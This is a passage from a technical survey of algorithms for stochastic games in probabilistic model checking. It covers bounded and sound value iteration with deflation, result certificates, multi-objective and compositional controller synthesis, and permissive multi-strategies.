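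A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games could still be slow on models given as program text, because its running time would be polynomial in the number of states, which can be exponential in the length of the program. It has been proved that no algorithm can be fast on every such model. For any computation of up to 2ᵐ steps, a short program can describe a game without chance whose winner depends on the computation's result. The controller claims that a memory cell holds a particular symbol at the end, and supports the claim by stating what the neighbouring cells held one step earlier. The environment challenges one of these statements, and the game continues back to the start of the computation, where the last claim can be checked against the input. Each position records only a cell, a time and a symbol, so about 2m yes-or-no variables and a few more are enough. The results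 of some computations of that length cannot be found in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all the games that encode them.

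## Value iteration with a proven error bound

Most tools solve stochastic games by value iteration, which is slow in the worst case but fast on many useful models. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) describes it as the default method in two leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm.

The estimates start at 0 outside the good states and rise towards the true values, but they often never reach them, so the program needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when no estimate has changed by more than a small tolerance in the last round.

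### What the usual stopping rule misses

Suppose a system stays in its current state with probability 0.999 and otherwise goes to the goal or to failure with equal probability. The value of this state is 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program stops after this round and reports 0.0005.

A small change shows only that progress is slow. In this state the remaining error is always 999 times the last change, and the program would need 6,212 rounds to come within 0.001 of the true value. A smaller tolerance reduces the error here, but for every tolerance there is a slower state that makes the program stop too early. Measuring the change relative to the estimate doesn't solve the problem either. With a relative tolerance of 0.001, the program stops after 694 rounds and reports about 0.25.

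The estimates are still valid lower bounds, so a controller that tries to reach the goal can do at least as well as the program reports. The same error is dangerous for a safety objective. If the goal in this example is a collision, the program reports a risk of 0.0005 when the true risk is 0.5, so it would wrongly report that the system meets a requirement that the risk be at most 0.01.

Such slow states seem to be rare in practice. Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, report that the usual rule gave accurate results on all available realistic case studies, although it failed on a few artificial ones. But a user cannot tell from the output whether a result is accurate.

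According to *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018), the only earlier method with a guarantee was to run N² iterations and round the result to the nearest multiple of 1/N. N grows exponentially with the number of states, so this method is infeasible even for small games.

### A second estimate from above

Bounded value iteration keeps a lower estimate L and an upper estimate U for every state. L starts as before. U starts at 0 in states with no path to the goal, which the program finds by searching the graph, and at 1 in all other states. The program then applies the same update to both estimates.

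If U is at least the true value in every state before a round, it still is afterwards, because raising a successor's estimate never lowers a state's updated value, and updating the true values leaves them unchanged. The true value therefore always lies between L and U, and the program can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

In the slow state, the first round raises L to 0.0005 and lowers U to 0.9995. The gap is still 0.999, so the program continues, and it takes 6,905 rounds in total to bring the gap below 0.001. The second estimate lets a user who stops the program early see how far off the result could be, but it does not make value iteration faster.

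Researchers had a version of this method that works for all MDPs by 2014. Kelmendi and colleagues gave the first version for turn-based stochastic games in 2018. In both cases, the main difficulty was that the upper estimate can converge to a number above the true value.

### How end components block the upper estimate

An end component is a non-empty set T of states for which there is a set of actions that never lead outside T and that connect every state in T to every other. If the players choose only these actions, the play stays in T forever.

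An example game has two main states, a and b. At a, the controller can either go to b or exit, which leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and to failure otherwise. At b, the environment can either return to a or exit, which leads to the goal with probability 0.8. The states a and b form an end component because play can alternate between them forever.

The value of both states is 0.5. If the controller keeps going to b, the environment keeps returning to a, and the play never reaches the goal. The controller's best choice is therefore to exit at a, and the environment's best choice at b is to return there. The estimates develop as follows:

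| Round | L(a) | L(b) | U(a) | U(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 and later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The upper estimate stays at 0.8 because moving from a to b appears to be worth 0.8, and so does returning from b to a, so each state's estimate keeps the other's at 0.8. The equations for the two states, V(a) = max(0.5, V(b)) and V(b) = min(0.8, V(a)), hold whenever V(a) and V(b) are the same number between 0.5 and 0.8. The lower estimates converge to the least solution, which is the true one, and the upper estimates converge to the greatest.

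Some end components don't stop the upper estimate from converging. If the controller's exit were worth 0.8 and the environment's 0.5, both players would want to leave, and the equations' only solution would be V(a) = 0.8 and V(b) = 0.5. Kelmendi and colleagues prove that the upper estimate can get stuck only if the game has a "bloated" end component, one in which the environment's best exit is worth more than the controller's. An environment without any exit counts as having one worth 1. The environment has no exit in the example of the robot that can wait at a door or go through it, and the upper estimate there never falls below 1.

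### Deflation step by step

Kelmendi and colleagues repair the upper estimate by lowering it to what the controller could achieve by leaving the end component. They call this deflation. Each round has six steps, shown here with the figures for a and b, starting from the stuck estimates in the table:

1. Update L and U once in every state. Both lower estimates are 0.5 and both upper ones 0.8.
2. In each of the environment's states, set aside every action that looks worse for the environment than its best one, judging by L. At b, exiting would give the controller 0.8 and returning only 0.5, so the program sets "exit" aside.
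3. Find the largest end components that remain. Here there is one, consisting of a and b.
4. In each of them, find the controller's best exit, which is the highest average of U over those of its actions that can lead outside. The only such action is "exit" at a, with 0.5. (If the controller has no exit, the figure is 0.)
5. Lower U to this figure in every state of the set where it is higher. U(a) and U(b) both fall to 0.5.
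6. Stop if the gap between L and U is small enough. Otherwise, restore the actions set aside in step 2 and start another round.

Step 2 is a guess, because L may still be far from the true values, but a wrong guess cannot push U below them. In every end component, each environment state has at least one action that keeps the play inside. If the environment always uses these actions, the controller has to leave by one of its own exits or never reach the goal. So no state in the component can have a higher value than the controller's best exit.

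### Why games are harder than MDPs

In an MDP, the decision maker can move from any state of an end component to any other, so it can always reach the best exit. All the states in the component therefore have the same value, and a tool can merge them into one state before value iteration starts. The merged model has no end components that keep the upper estimate from converging, so deflation is unnecessary.

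Merging can give wrong values in a game. Suppose an attendant in a hall sends a robot into the left or the right room. From either room, the robot can return to the hall or leave through a door. The door in the left room leads to success with probability 0.3, and the one in the right room with probability 0.7. An attendant who plays against the robot always sends it left, so the hall and the left room have value 0.3 and the right room has value 0.7. The hall and both rooms form an end component, but a program that merged them would report 0.7 for the hall.

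Deflating the whole set at once would leave the upper estimate for the hall at 0.7 too. Step 2 prevents this by ignoring the attendant's option to send the robot right. This leaves an end component made up of the hall and the left room, whose best exit is worth 0.3.

Once the program has proved that the left door is worse, it could safely merge the hall with the left room. But in most models the values of the doors are estimates that are still changing. If the two doors are equally good, the program may never be able to prove it, because the estimates only approach the true values. Deflation doesn't require this proof, because the program can select different sets in the next round.

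### Why the two estimates meet

The lower estimates are known to converge to the true values, so the proof has to show that the upper estimates do too. Suppose the upper estimates remain above the true values in some states, and let D be the set of states where the remaining gap is largest.

The gap for an action is the average of the gaps of its successors. If the estimates in D depended on actions that can lead outside D, this average would include some smaller gaps, and another round would reduce the gap in D. The estimates in D must therefore depend only on one another, so D contains an end component. Deflation limits the upper estimate there to that of one of the controller's exits. Since that exit can lead to states with a smaller gap, the gap in D must shrink, which contradicts the assumption.

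The argument also requires L to become accurate enough for step 2 to exclude the environment's inferior actions. This happens after finitely many rounds because a game has finitely many actions. There is therefore a smallest difference in value between a best action and an inferior one, and L's error eventually falls below it.

The proof guarantees that the program eventually stops, but not that it stops soon. In *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020), Phalakarn, Takisaka and colleagues point out that for any number of rounds, there is a game in which L is still far too low after that many rounds.

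The two bounds can also save work. Kelmendi and colleagues describe a variant that simulates plays and updates only the states it visits, yet its final bounds are just as reliable. In the simulation, the controller picks the action with the highest U and the environment picks the one with the lowest L. States that the simulation rarely reaches can keep their initial bounds of 0 and 1 if they hardly affect the starting state's value, and the program may never have to construct them.

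### Other ways to obtain an upper bound

Deflation repeatedly computes end components, which takes most of the running time in some models. Phalakarn and colleagues avoid this by looking at whole paths to the goal. In each round, their program keeps only the environment actions that are best under L. It then links state s to state t if some remaining action can lead from s to t, and weights the link by the highest average of U that any such action gives. The width of a path is its smallest link weight. The new upper estimate for a state is the width of the widest path from there to the goal, unless the old estimate was already lower.

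In the game of a and b, the link from a to the goal has weight 0.5, and the links between a and b have weight 0.8. Every path to the goal must use the link from a to the goal, because the program has excluded the environment's exit. The widest path from either state therefore has width 0.5. Going round the loop between a and b cannot make a path wider, so the end component does not cause a problem.

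This estimate is never too low, because every state with a positive value has a path to the goal along which the true value never falls. Each link on that path weighs at least as much as the value of the starting state, so the widest path is at least that wide. Standard route-planning algorithms find widest paths quickly.

Optimistic value iteration computes only lower estimates until they seem to have settled. Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues extended it from MDPs to games. Their program runs ordinary value iteration with the usual stopping rule, adds the permitted error ε to every positive estimate, and applies the update once to test whether the result is an upper bound. If no number rises, every number is at or above the true value, because the true values are the least solution of the equations and never exceed the numbers in any list that the update does not raise.

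In the slow state with ε = 0.001, the first guess is 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015. The update raises this to about 0.0020, so the test fails and the program continues. Once L reaches 0.4994, the guess is 0.5004. The update lowers it slightly, which proves that the value is between 0.4994 and 0.5004, so the program can stop. If a guess fails, the program improves it for a limited number of rounds, then halves the tolerance of the stopping rule and tries again. In games, the program also deflates the guess, because the original method relied on merging end components first. The method works well when L settles quickly and U would converge slowly.

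Neither method helps much with the slow state itself, where L needs thousands of rounds. Sound value iteration does, because it uses the regularity of the loop. For each state it computes the probability r of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability q of still being undecided after k steps. If the system could always start again from the same state when undecided, its chance of success would be

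r + q·r + q²·r + … = r / (1 − q).

The smallest and largest values of this expression over all undecided states, l and u, bound the value of every undecided state. Each state's value is therefore between r + q·l and r + q·u. In the slow state, one step gives r = 0.0005 and q = 0.999. Both bounds are 0.0005/0.001 = 0.5, so the program has the exact answer after one round instead of 6,905.

When there are several actions to choose from, this formula can overshoot, because the best action for the current bound may not be the best for the new one. The program therefore moves the bound only as far as its current choices remain optimal. In end components, q can stay at 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. Ordinary deflation works by lowering a separate upper estimate for each state, so it does not apply to this program, which stores no such estimates.

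Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger solved this in 2025. Their program makes the controller take the best exit of each end component, removes the states with that exit, and repeats the search among the remaining states. They also needed a "delay" action, which lets a controller state keep its old values when an update would worsen its upper bound. Without it, two linked states can alternate as the best exit forever, each losing its progress when the other becomes the best exit. They present the method mainly as a theoretical basis for faster tools.

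### Simultaneous moves and parity conditions

Concurrent games have the same problem with end components, but deflation is much harder to define for them. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, illustrate this with a variant of "hide or run" in which the robot may slip. If the robot runs while the opponent waits, it reaches the gate, stays where it is or falls and loses, each with probability 1/3. The lower estimates (0, 0.25, 0.36 and so on) rise toward the true value of 0.5, but the upper estimate stays at 1. This is because hiding seems to guarantee 1. If the opponent throws, the robot wins, and if the opponent waits, the game stays in the same state, whose upper estimate is 1.

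Always hiding can keep the robot there forever, and, as in the original game, whatever positive probability of running it chooses, another would do better. The program has to compare whole sets of random strategies, and some of these sets have no best member, whereas in a turn-based game it can compare the exits one action at a time. Grobelna and colleagues define deflation using these sets and prove that the upper estimate then converges. The worst-case number of rounds is still doubly exponential.

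*Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) had already proposed a form of deflation for these games. Grobelna and colleagues report that the earlier published stopping criteria were flawed. One could return an upper bound below the true value, and another failed to converge in games with end components. A published proof therefore does not always make an error bound trustworthy, so individual results are worth checking.

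For turn-based parity games, the true values may be neither the least nor the greatest solution of the equations. Suppose a game has two states, one with an even number and one with an odd number, and play stays forever in whichever it enters. The controller wins with probability 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The equation for each state is just V = V, so the least solution assigns 0 to both states and the greatest assigns 1 to both.

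*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) presents the first bounded value iteration algorithm for these games. Besides updating the estimates, the algorithm computes where each player could win with probability 1 if the play stayed within certain parts of the game. It corrects the estimates on the assumption that neither player will stay where the other is certain to win. Those parts of the game change with the estimates, so the algorithm must keep recomputing where each player could win. Earlier algorithms used strategy iteration, which solves a whole MDP in every round.

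### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but most programs store numbers to about 16 digits. Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues give an example in which rounding prevents a correct algorithm from stopping. In a chain of states, the system is equally likely to stay where it is or move to the next state. The last state leads to the goal with probability 0.6, so every state has value 0.6. To save time and memory, the program solves the states one at a time, starting from the end of the chain, each to a precision of one in a million.

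The error in each state carries over to the state before it. Nineteen states before the end, the bounds are 0.5999994 and 0.6000004000000001. The gap is still very slightly too large for the program to stop, but the next improvement is too small for the computer's number format, so the program keeps running without improving the bounds.

The remedy is to compute exact values for one part of the model before moving on to the next. The program takes a strategy for each player from the approximate values, then solves a system of linear equations to get the exact values under those two strategies. It then checks in every state whether the player who chooses there could do better with another action. If so, it continues with strategy iteration.

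This local check is not enough by itself. In the game of a and b, "go to b" and the environment's "exit" give both states the value 0.8, and neither player can improve on this by changing one action. The result therefore also depends on selecting the strategies correctly. Azeem and colleagues prove that the method returns the exact values when its selection rules exclude such cases.

### Results that an independent checker can confirm

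A user doesn't have to trust a large program if it produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Finding a bound may take thousands of rounds, but checking one often takes a single pass through the model. The checker can therefore use exact fractions, which are slower but avoid rounding errors.

The simplest case is a safety objective, where the controller needs an upper bound on the risk. The certificate gives a number u(s) for each state s, with u(s) = 1 in the bad states, and the checker confirms that

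- in each of the controller's other states, at least one action has an average of u over its successors that is no greater than u(s);
- in each of the environment's other states, this is true of every action.

If the controller uses only actions that pass the test, u does not rise on average, whatever the environment does. The probability of ever reaching a bad state from s is then at most u(s). In the collision example, the check detects the error of the usual stopping rule. For u = 0.0005, the average over the successors is 0.999 × 0.0005 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.001, which is greater than u, so the checker rejects the certificate. For u = 0.5, the average is exactly 0.5, and the checker accepts it.

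A guarantee of reaching a goal needs more evidence than the values alone, because states in a loop can satisfy their equations with values that are too high. For example, 0.8 for both a and b satisfies the equations, although the controller can guarantee only 0.5. The certificate must therefore also include the controller's strategy. The checker tests the values against the constraints of the linear program for that fixed strategy, which require 0 wherever the environment can keep the play away from the goal. If the strategy is "go to b", the environment can stay in the loop, so the checker rejects 0.8. The checker accepts 0.5 for both states if the strategy is "exit".

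*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates of this kind from MDPs to turn-based stochastic games. For a parity objective, the certificate has two parts. The first proves that the controller keeps the play inside a safe region with probability at least λ. The second proves that, with probability 1, a play either leaves the region or satisfies the parity condition. Together they show that the controller meets the objective with probability at least λ.

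In one example, a robot must maintain the machines in a factory forever while entering a radiation area only finitely often. If it takes a risky path to the factory, it gets permanently stuck with probability 0.5. The first part of the evidence then gives λ = 0.5, provided nothing else takes the robot out of the safe region. The second part must show that a robot that stays in this region keeps returning to the machines and eventually stops visiting the radiation area.

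Each certificate covers many strategies, so the robot can choose among the permitted actions later, when it knows more. The general method for finding certificates is heuristic and may miss some strategies that meet the requirement. The theory is stronger for strategies that are optimal from every state, because a certificate for them always allows at least one such strategy and allows only strategies of this kind. Baier and colleagues have implemented the method in a prototype.

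A checker should also build its own list of states and transitions from the model's source text. If it uses the solver's list, it will not detect the solver's mistakes in translating the model, and it may accept a valid proof about the wrong game.

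## Several objectives at once and controllers built from parts

The guarantees so far bound one probability or one expectation at a time, but many controllers must meet several bounds at once. A robot may need to avoid collisions and deliver on time, each with high probability, and the best strategy for one can be poor for the other.

### Meeting two bounds with a mixture

Suppose a robot can cross a busy floor in two ways. With the cautious action A, it avoids collisions with probability 0.9 and delivers on time with probability 0.2. With the brisk action B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. A light bump counts as a collision but does not stop the delivery. The robot must avoid collisions with probability at least 0.7 and deliver on time with probability at least 0.55, so A fails the delivery requirement and B fails the collision requirement.

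If the robot picks A with probability p and B otherwise, it gets

(0.6 + 0.3p, 0.8 − 0.6p).

Both bounds hold for any p between 1/3 and 5/12. With p = 0.4, the result is (0.72, 0.56).

A vector of bounds is achievable if a single strategy of the controller guarantees all of them against every strategy of the environment. The Pareto set contains the vectors that the controller can achieve or approach arbitrarily closely, and in which no entry can rise without another falling. Here it is the line segment from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.8). A conjunction requires all the bounds to hold, while a disjunction requires only at least one, and which one holds may depend on what the environment does.

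The mixture meets the bounds only on average over the robot's random choices. The robot uses B on 60% of trips, and the risk of a collision on those trips is 0.4. A trip may also meet one objective and fail the other, so success probabilities of 0.72 and 0.56 guarantee only a 0.28 probability of a safe and punctual trip. An engineer who needs both on the same trip should make "on time without a collision" a single objective. Winkler and Weininger (2021), in *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives*, add that random choices are undesirable or meaningless in some applications, such as medicine and product design.

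Mixing can fail when the bounds have to hold with probability 1. Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche (2016), in *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, give a game with one irrevocable choice between long-run average rewards of (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). Choosing by a fair coin flip gives expected averages of (0, 0), but every run has an average of −1/2 in one of the two entries.

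### What an opponent changes

In a game, the environment can choose which objective to make worse. Suppose that after action B, a worker can either crowd the robot, which gives (0.4, 0.8), or hold up the lift, which gives (0.6, 0.5). The worker cannot do both, but the robot's bounds must hold in either case, so B now guarantees only (0.4, 0.5). No mixture of A and B reaches 0.55 for delivery. If the worker crowded the robot on half the trips and held up the lift on the rest, B would give (0.5, 0.65), which is higher than the guarantee for both objectives.

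Determinacy can also fail. In a game adapted from Winkler and Weininger, a coin toss decides whether the robot or the worker chooses which of two rooms receives a parcel. The robot wants each room to receive it with probability at least 0.5. If the worker commits first, to room 1 with probability q, the robot can choose room 1 with probability 1 − q, and each room then receives the parcel with probability exactly 0.5. If the robot commits first, the worker can always choose the room the robot favours, and the other room then receives the parcel with probability at most 0.25. The robot therefore cannot guarantee its two bounds, but no single worker strategy defeats every robot strategy.

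Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) note in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* that two objectives are enough for this to happen, and that optimal strategies may not exist. When a requirement fails, an engineer can therefore no longer count on getting a single worker strategy as a counterexample.

Winkler and Weininger suggest letting the environment commit to its strategy first when the controller can observe the environment, for example when a heating system has sensors that detect which doors are open. This is optimistic, because the controller then also knows how people will move the doors later, which the sensors cannot detect.

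### Iterating on sets of vectors

For conjunctions, a program can approximate the Pareto set with a form of value iteration that stores a set of achievable vectors for each state instead of a number. Chen and colleagues update the sets as follows:

- In a controller state, the new set contains every mixture of vectors from the successors' sets, because the controller can choose at random.
- In an environment state, it contains only the vectors that belong to all the successors' sets.
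- In a chance state, it contains the averages of one vector from each successor's set, weighted by the transition probabilities.

The program then adds any reward earned in the state and includes all smaller vectors. In the example, the sets below (0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5) overlap in the set below (0.4, 0.5), which the program mixes with A.

Chen and colleagues prove an error bound for stopping games, in which the play reaches a final state with probability 1 whatever the players do. The number of rounds in the bound can be very large, though many games need far fewer. For two objectives, rewards of at most 1, a smallest transition probability of 0.5 and an error of 0.01, the bound is about 149,000 rounds for 10 states and 465 million for 20.

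Each round also takes more computation than in ordinary value iteration. The program stores a set by its corners, and Parker says the weighted average takes the most computation of any operation. Averaging two sets with 100 corners each can produce a set with up to 10,000. Rounding the corners saves time but loses precision.

### Memory that changes at random

Some conjunctions require a controller to keep adjusting its probabilities forever. In an example by Chen and colleagues, every play ends in one of three targets, and the controller must reach each with probability at least 1/3, and therefore exactly 1/3. In every round, the environment may call a check that gives target 1 exactly a third of the undecided probability, so target 1 must already have received exactly a third of the decided probability. A similar check later in the round applies to target 2. Every correction for one target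 leaves too little for the other, so the next correction must be larger. The controller must send the play to target 1 with probability 1/3 at its first chance, then 2/3, 5/6, 11/12 and so on. These numbers never repeat, so a controller whose memory is finite and changes by fixed rules cannot produce them.

One bit of memory is enough if the bit changes at random. It starts "on" with probability 2/3, and the controller sends the play straight to the target only when the bit is off. Once per round, if the bit is on, it switches off with probability 1/2. The probability that it is off is then 1/3, 2/3, 5/6, 11/12 and so on, as required. The controller can use the same bit, with fixed probabilities, for its choices after a check.

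In a stochastic memory update, a controller chooses its next memory state at random. Basset and colleagues prove that such updates add no power if memory is unlimited, because a controller can instead track the probability of each memory state. But stochastic updates can make a controller much smaller.

Parker describes how a program builds such a controller from the final sets. The controller's memory holds one corner of the current state's set, which gives the bounds it still has to achieve. When the environment moves to a new state, those bounds also lie in the new state's set, so they equal a mixture of its corners or lie below such a mixture. The controller draws a corner at random, using the mixture's weights as probabilities, and then aims for that corner. To achieve (0.72, 0.56) in the first example, it draws (0.9, 0.2) with probability 0.4 and (0.6, 0.8) with probability 0.6. The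 environment may see the result of a draw, because every corner is achievable from that state, but it must not be able to predict later draws.

### Requirements with alternatives

A controller may achieve a disjunction even if it cannot guarantee any one of its parts. If the worker alone decides where the parcel goes, the robot cannot guarantee a positive probability for either room. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more.

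Chen and colleagues prove that this argument works in general, up to an arbitrarily small margin. A controller achieves a disjunction of expected totals if it can keep some weighted sum of them high enough. A weighted sum is a single objective, so a memoryless deterministic strategy suffices. If a requirement mixes "and" with "or", a program can reduce it to a conjunction by replacing each group of alternatives with a weighted sum, although the weights are difficult to find.

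Value iteration needs more information for disjunctions, because the Pareto sets of the next states do not determine the Pareto set of the current one. Winkler and Weininger therefore store several sets for each state. Each set belongs to one deterministic controller strategy and holds the combinations of failure probabilities that the environment can force against it. If one set contains another, they discard the larger one, because the controller prefers the strategy that leaves the environment fewer possibilities. They tested this on 100 random 10-state games in which at least one state needed more than one set. Even with the discarding, half the games did not complete 100 rounds within the 10-second limit.

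### Which problems an algorithm can decide

The table combines results from Chen and colleagues, Basset and colleagues, and Winkler and Weininger. In it, n is the number of objectives, and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

| Requirement | Deciding whether the controller can achieve it |
|---|---|
| all of several reachability bounds | open in 2021, but a program can approximate the Pareto set |
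| the same, without random choices by the controller | undecidable, even in stopping games |
| both of two bounds on expected totals, in a stopping game | decidable |
| at least one of several bounds on expected totals | NP-complete |
| at least one of several reachability or safety bounds | PSPACE-hard and in NEXP; may need 2ⁿ − 1 memory states |
| at least one of several reachability or safety objectives with probability 1 | polynomial time |
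| all of several long-run averages, with probability 1 | in coNP |

The undecidability proof encodes a simple computer in a game. The controller must represent the computer's counters by the probabilities with which it reaches certain targets, and the environment can check that it updates them correctly. A deterministic winning strategy exists only if the computer never stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program. The proof does not cover controllers that may choose at random. An approximation is often enough for engineers who can accept a small margin.

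The exponential memory in the table comes from having to remember which targets the play has already visited. If the play ends at the first target, this memory is unnecessary and the problem is NP-complete.

Lexicographic objectives avoid trade-offs by ranking the aims. The controller maximises its guaranteed safety first and uses delivery only to choose among the strategies that are best for safety. In the first example it chooses A, with (0.9, 0.2), and would still do so if B offered a 0.899 probability of safety and certain delivery. According to Winkler and Weininger, ranked reachability and safety objectives reduce to single-objective problems, so a program need not compute a Pareto set. The ranking is appropriate when no gain in delivery could justify any loss of safety. Otherwise, a minimum probability of safety expresses the requirement better.

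### Building a controller from components

Large games take even more computation to solve when the program works with sets of vectors, so it helps to avoid building the whole game. In *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche proposed a way to combine component games that take their shared actions together. The program computes a controller for each component without using the internal details of the other components.

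Suppose that the components are a charging station G₁ and a robot G₂. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component achieves if the rest of the system behaves as assumed. Let A be "power is available at least 90% of the time" and B be "the robot delivers at least ten parts an hour". The composition rule is:

```
if    strategy σ₁ guarantees A in G₁
and   strategy σ₂ guarantees "if A, then B" in G₂
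then  σ₁ and σ₂ together guarantee B in the combined game G₁ ‖ G₂
```

By itself, the robot could satisfy "if A, then B" by causing a power cut. This does not help in the combined system, because the station guarantees A whatever the robot does. The rule would be unsound if the station needed B to guarantee A, because "if A, then B" and "if B, then A" are both true when there is no power and no delivery.

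Basset and colleagues justify the rule by fixing the two controllers' strategies, which leaves a system in which only the environment and chance make choices. Researchers already had composition rules for such systems, and Basset and colleagues prove that each of those rules yields a rule for synthesising controllers in games. The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- Every action that a controller chooses in its component remains under the control of the controllers in the combined game.
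- The environment's strategy is fair, which means roughly that it cannot stop one component from moving for ever.
- The contracts depend only on the sequence of visible actions, not on the number of steps between them.

Plain long-run averages violate the last condition. A station that supplies power in every one of its own steps has an average of 1. If the robot takes one step after each of the station's steps, the average over all steps drops to 1/2, even though the station works as before. A ratio such as powered time per hour avoids this problem if the contract counts both quantities by visible actions. Basset, Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended the composition rules to such ratios in *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Long-Run Objectives*.

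### An aircraft's electrical network

Parker reports a study that applied this method to an aircraft's electrical power network. Controllable switches route power from generators to buses, the conductors that distribute it. Generators can fail, and switches may respond with a delay. The network is divided into physically separate components for reliability. These components can supply each other with power but can exchange little information, so separate local controllers suit the hardware.

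The model has two components. Each has a contract with three bounds on long-run ratios, all of which must hold with probability 1. The aim is a good trade-off between the time that the buses have power and the failure rate. PRISM-games accepts bounds of this kind only as a conjunction, so each contract is a list of guarantees without an "if". With an accuracy of 0.01, a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory took the following times:

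| Switch delay in the model | States per component | Synthesis time for the two components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,296 | 586 s and 484 s |
| 1 | 24,744 | 3,325 s and 2,377 s |

With the delay, the whole network could have up to 24,744² ≈ 612 million states, compared with the roughly 6 million that PRISM-games could handle in single-objective examples. Solving the two local problems took about 95 minutes in total. Parker gives no time for the undivided network, so these results don't show how much time the division saved.

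### Finding contracts and losing achievable vectors

The designer has to supply the contracts, and a poor choice can make the local problems unsolvable. If the robot's contract assumes power 99% of the time and the station can guarantee only 95%, the rule cannot be applied. PRISM-games helps set the numbers by computing a Pareto set for each component and combining the sets. The designer picks a target for the whole system, and the program derives matching local bounds. The designer still has to decide which quantities the contracts should cover. Basset and colleagues point out that automatically synthesizing components for an arbitrary temporal-logic requirement on the whole system is undecidable.

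The combined Pareto set may also omit vectors that the whole system could achieve. *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Games* acknowledges that the method gains efficiency by restricting the class of controllers. In the workshop, the contract allows power cuts 10% of the time, so the robot has to prepare for cuts at the worst moments, such as halfway through a delivery. If the station actually cuts the power only at night, the robot could deliver more than it can guarantee under the contract. Any vector the method finds is achievable, but if none meets the requirement, a controller that does may still exist for the whole system.

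A more detailed contract can recover some of the loss, for example by also limiting power cuts during deliveries. Basset and colleagues' framework lets contracts combine several expected long-run bounds with "and", "or" and "if". However, each extra bound adds a dimension to the sets the program must compute. In a three-part temperature-control model that Parker reports, the component with two objectives took 69 seconds, while the two with three objectives took 829 and 734 seconds, although each had fewer states.

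## Permissive strategies and safety shields

Solving a game gives the engineer a strategy, but the engineer may already have a controller worth keeping. A neural network trained by trial and error may deliver parts faster than any strategy computed from a simplified model, though without a guarantee. The engineer can then use the solved game to determine which actions are acceptable in each state and let the existing controller choose among them.

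### Multi-strategies and penalties

A multi-strategy θ gives each of the controller's states s a non-empty set θ(s) of allowed actions. A strategy complies with θ if it uses only allowed actions. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) call a multi-strategy sound if every compliant strategy meets the requirement against every strategy of the environment. A program checks soundness by deleting the forbidden actions and letting one adversary make all the remaining choices, including the controller's. This turns the game into an MDP, which is easy to solve.

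In one example, a robot has to cross a small map in at most 5 moves on average while another robot may get in its way. Starting south takes 3.5 moves on average and starting east takes 5. Ordinary synthesis would return only "south". A sound multi-strategy can allow both, so if something unexpected closes the southern route, the robot can go east without any new computation.

To compare multi-strategies, the engineer assigns a penalty ψ(s, a) to forbidding action a in state s. Static penalties are simply added up over all states:

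penalty(θ) = Σ ψ(s, a), over all controller states s and all actions a that θ forbids there.

Dynamic penalties count only when the play visits the state with the ban, and the total is the worst-case expected sum, so a ban in a state that the system rarely reaches adds little to the total. In both cases the penalty values reflect the engineer's preferences and have no physical meaning.

A multi-strategy may also choose its allowed set at random, which can lower the penalty. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and the average reward must be at least 0.5. A deterministic multi-strategy has to forbid the action with reward 0, at a penalty of 1. A randomised one can forbid it half the time, at a penalty of 0.5. However, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy under static penalties. At the door where a robot can wait or go through, forbidding waiting with some probability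 ε > 0 in each round is enough, because the robot then goes through eventually. The penalty is proportional to ε, so a smaller ε always lowers it, but ε = 0 lets the robot wait for ever.

### The mixed-integer program

Dräger and colleagues find the most permissive deterministic multi-strategy with a mixed-integer linear program, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. The requirement is an expected total reward of at least b. (A reachability requirement has this form if reaching the target earns 1.) For static penalties, the program is:

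```
minimise    −x(s₀) + Σ ψ(s,a) · (1 − y(s,a))
subject to
  (1)  x(s₀) ≥ b
  (2)  Σₐ y(s,a) ≥ 1                                     controller's states
  (3)  x(s) ≤ r(s,a) + Σₜ P(s,a,t)·x(t) + 1 − y(s,a)     controller's states
  (4)  x(s) ≤ r(s,a) + Σₜ P(s,a,t)·x(t)                  environment's states
  (5)  x(s) ≤ α(s)                                       all states
  (6)  y(s,a) = 1 − α(s) + Σₜ β(s,a,t)                   all states
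  (7)  γ(t) < γ(s) + 1 − β(s,a,t) + r(s,a)               all successors t
```

The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it forbids it. In the environment's states, y(s, a) is fixed at 1. The variable x(s), between 0 and 1, is a reward that every compliant strategy guarantees from s. Constraint (2) requires at least one allowed action in each of the controller's states. Constraint (3) keeps x(s) no higher than the expected total reward from any allowed action. For a forbidden action, the extra 1 on the right means the constraint always holds, because the rewards are scaled so that no expected total reaches 1. The term −x(s₀) only breaks ties between equally permissive solutions.

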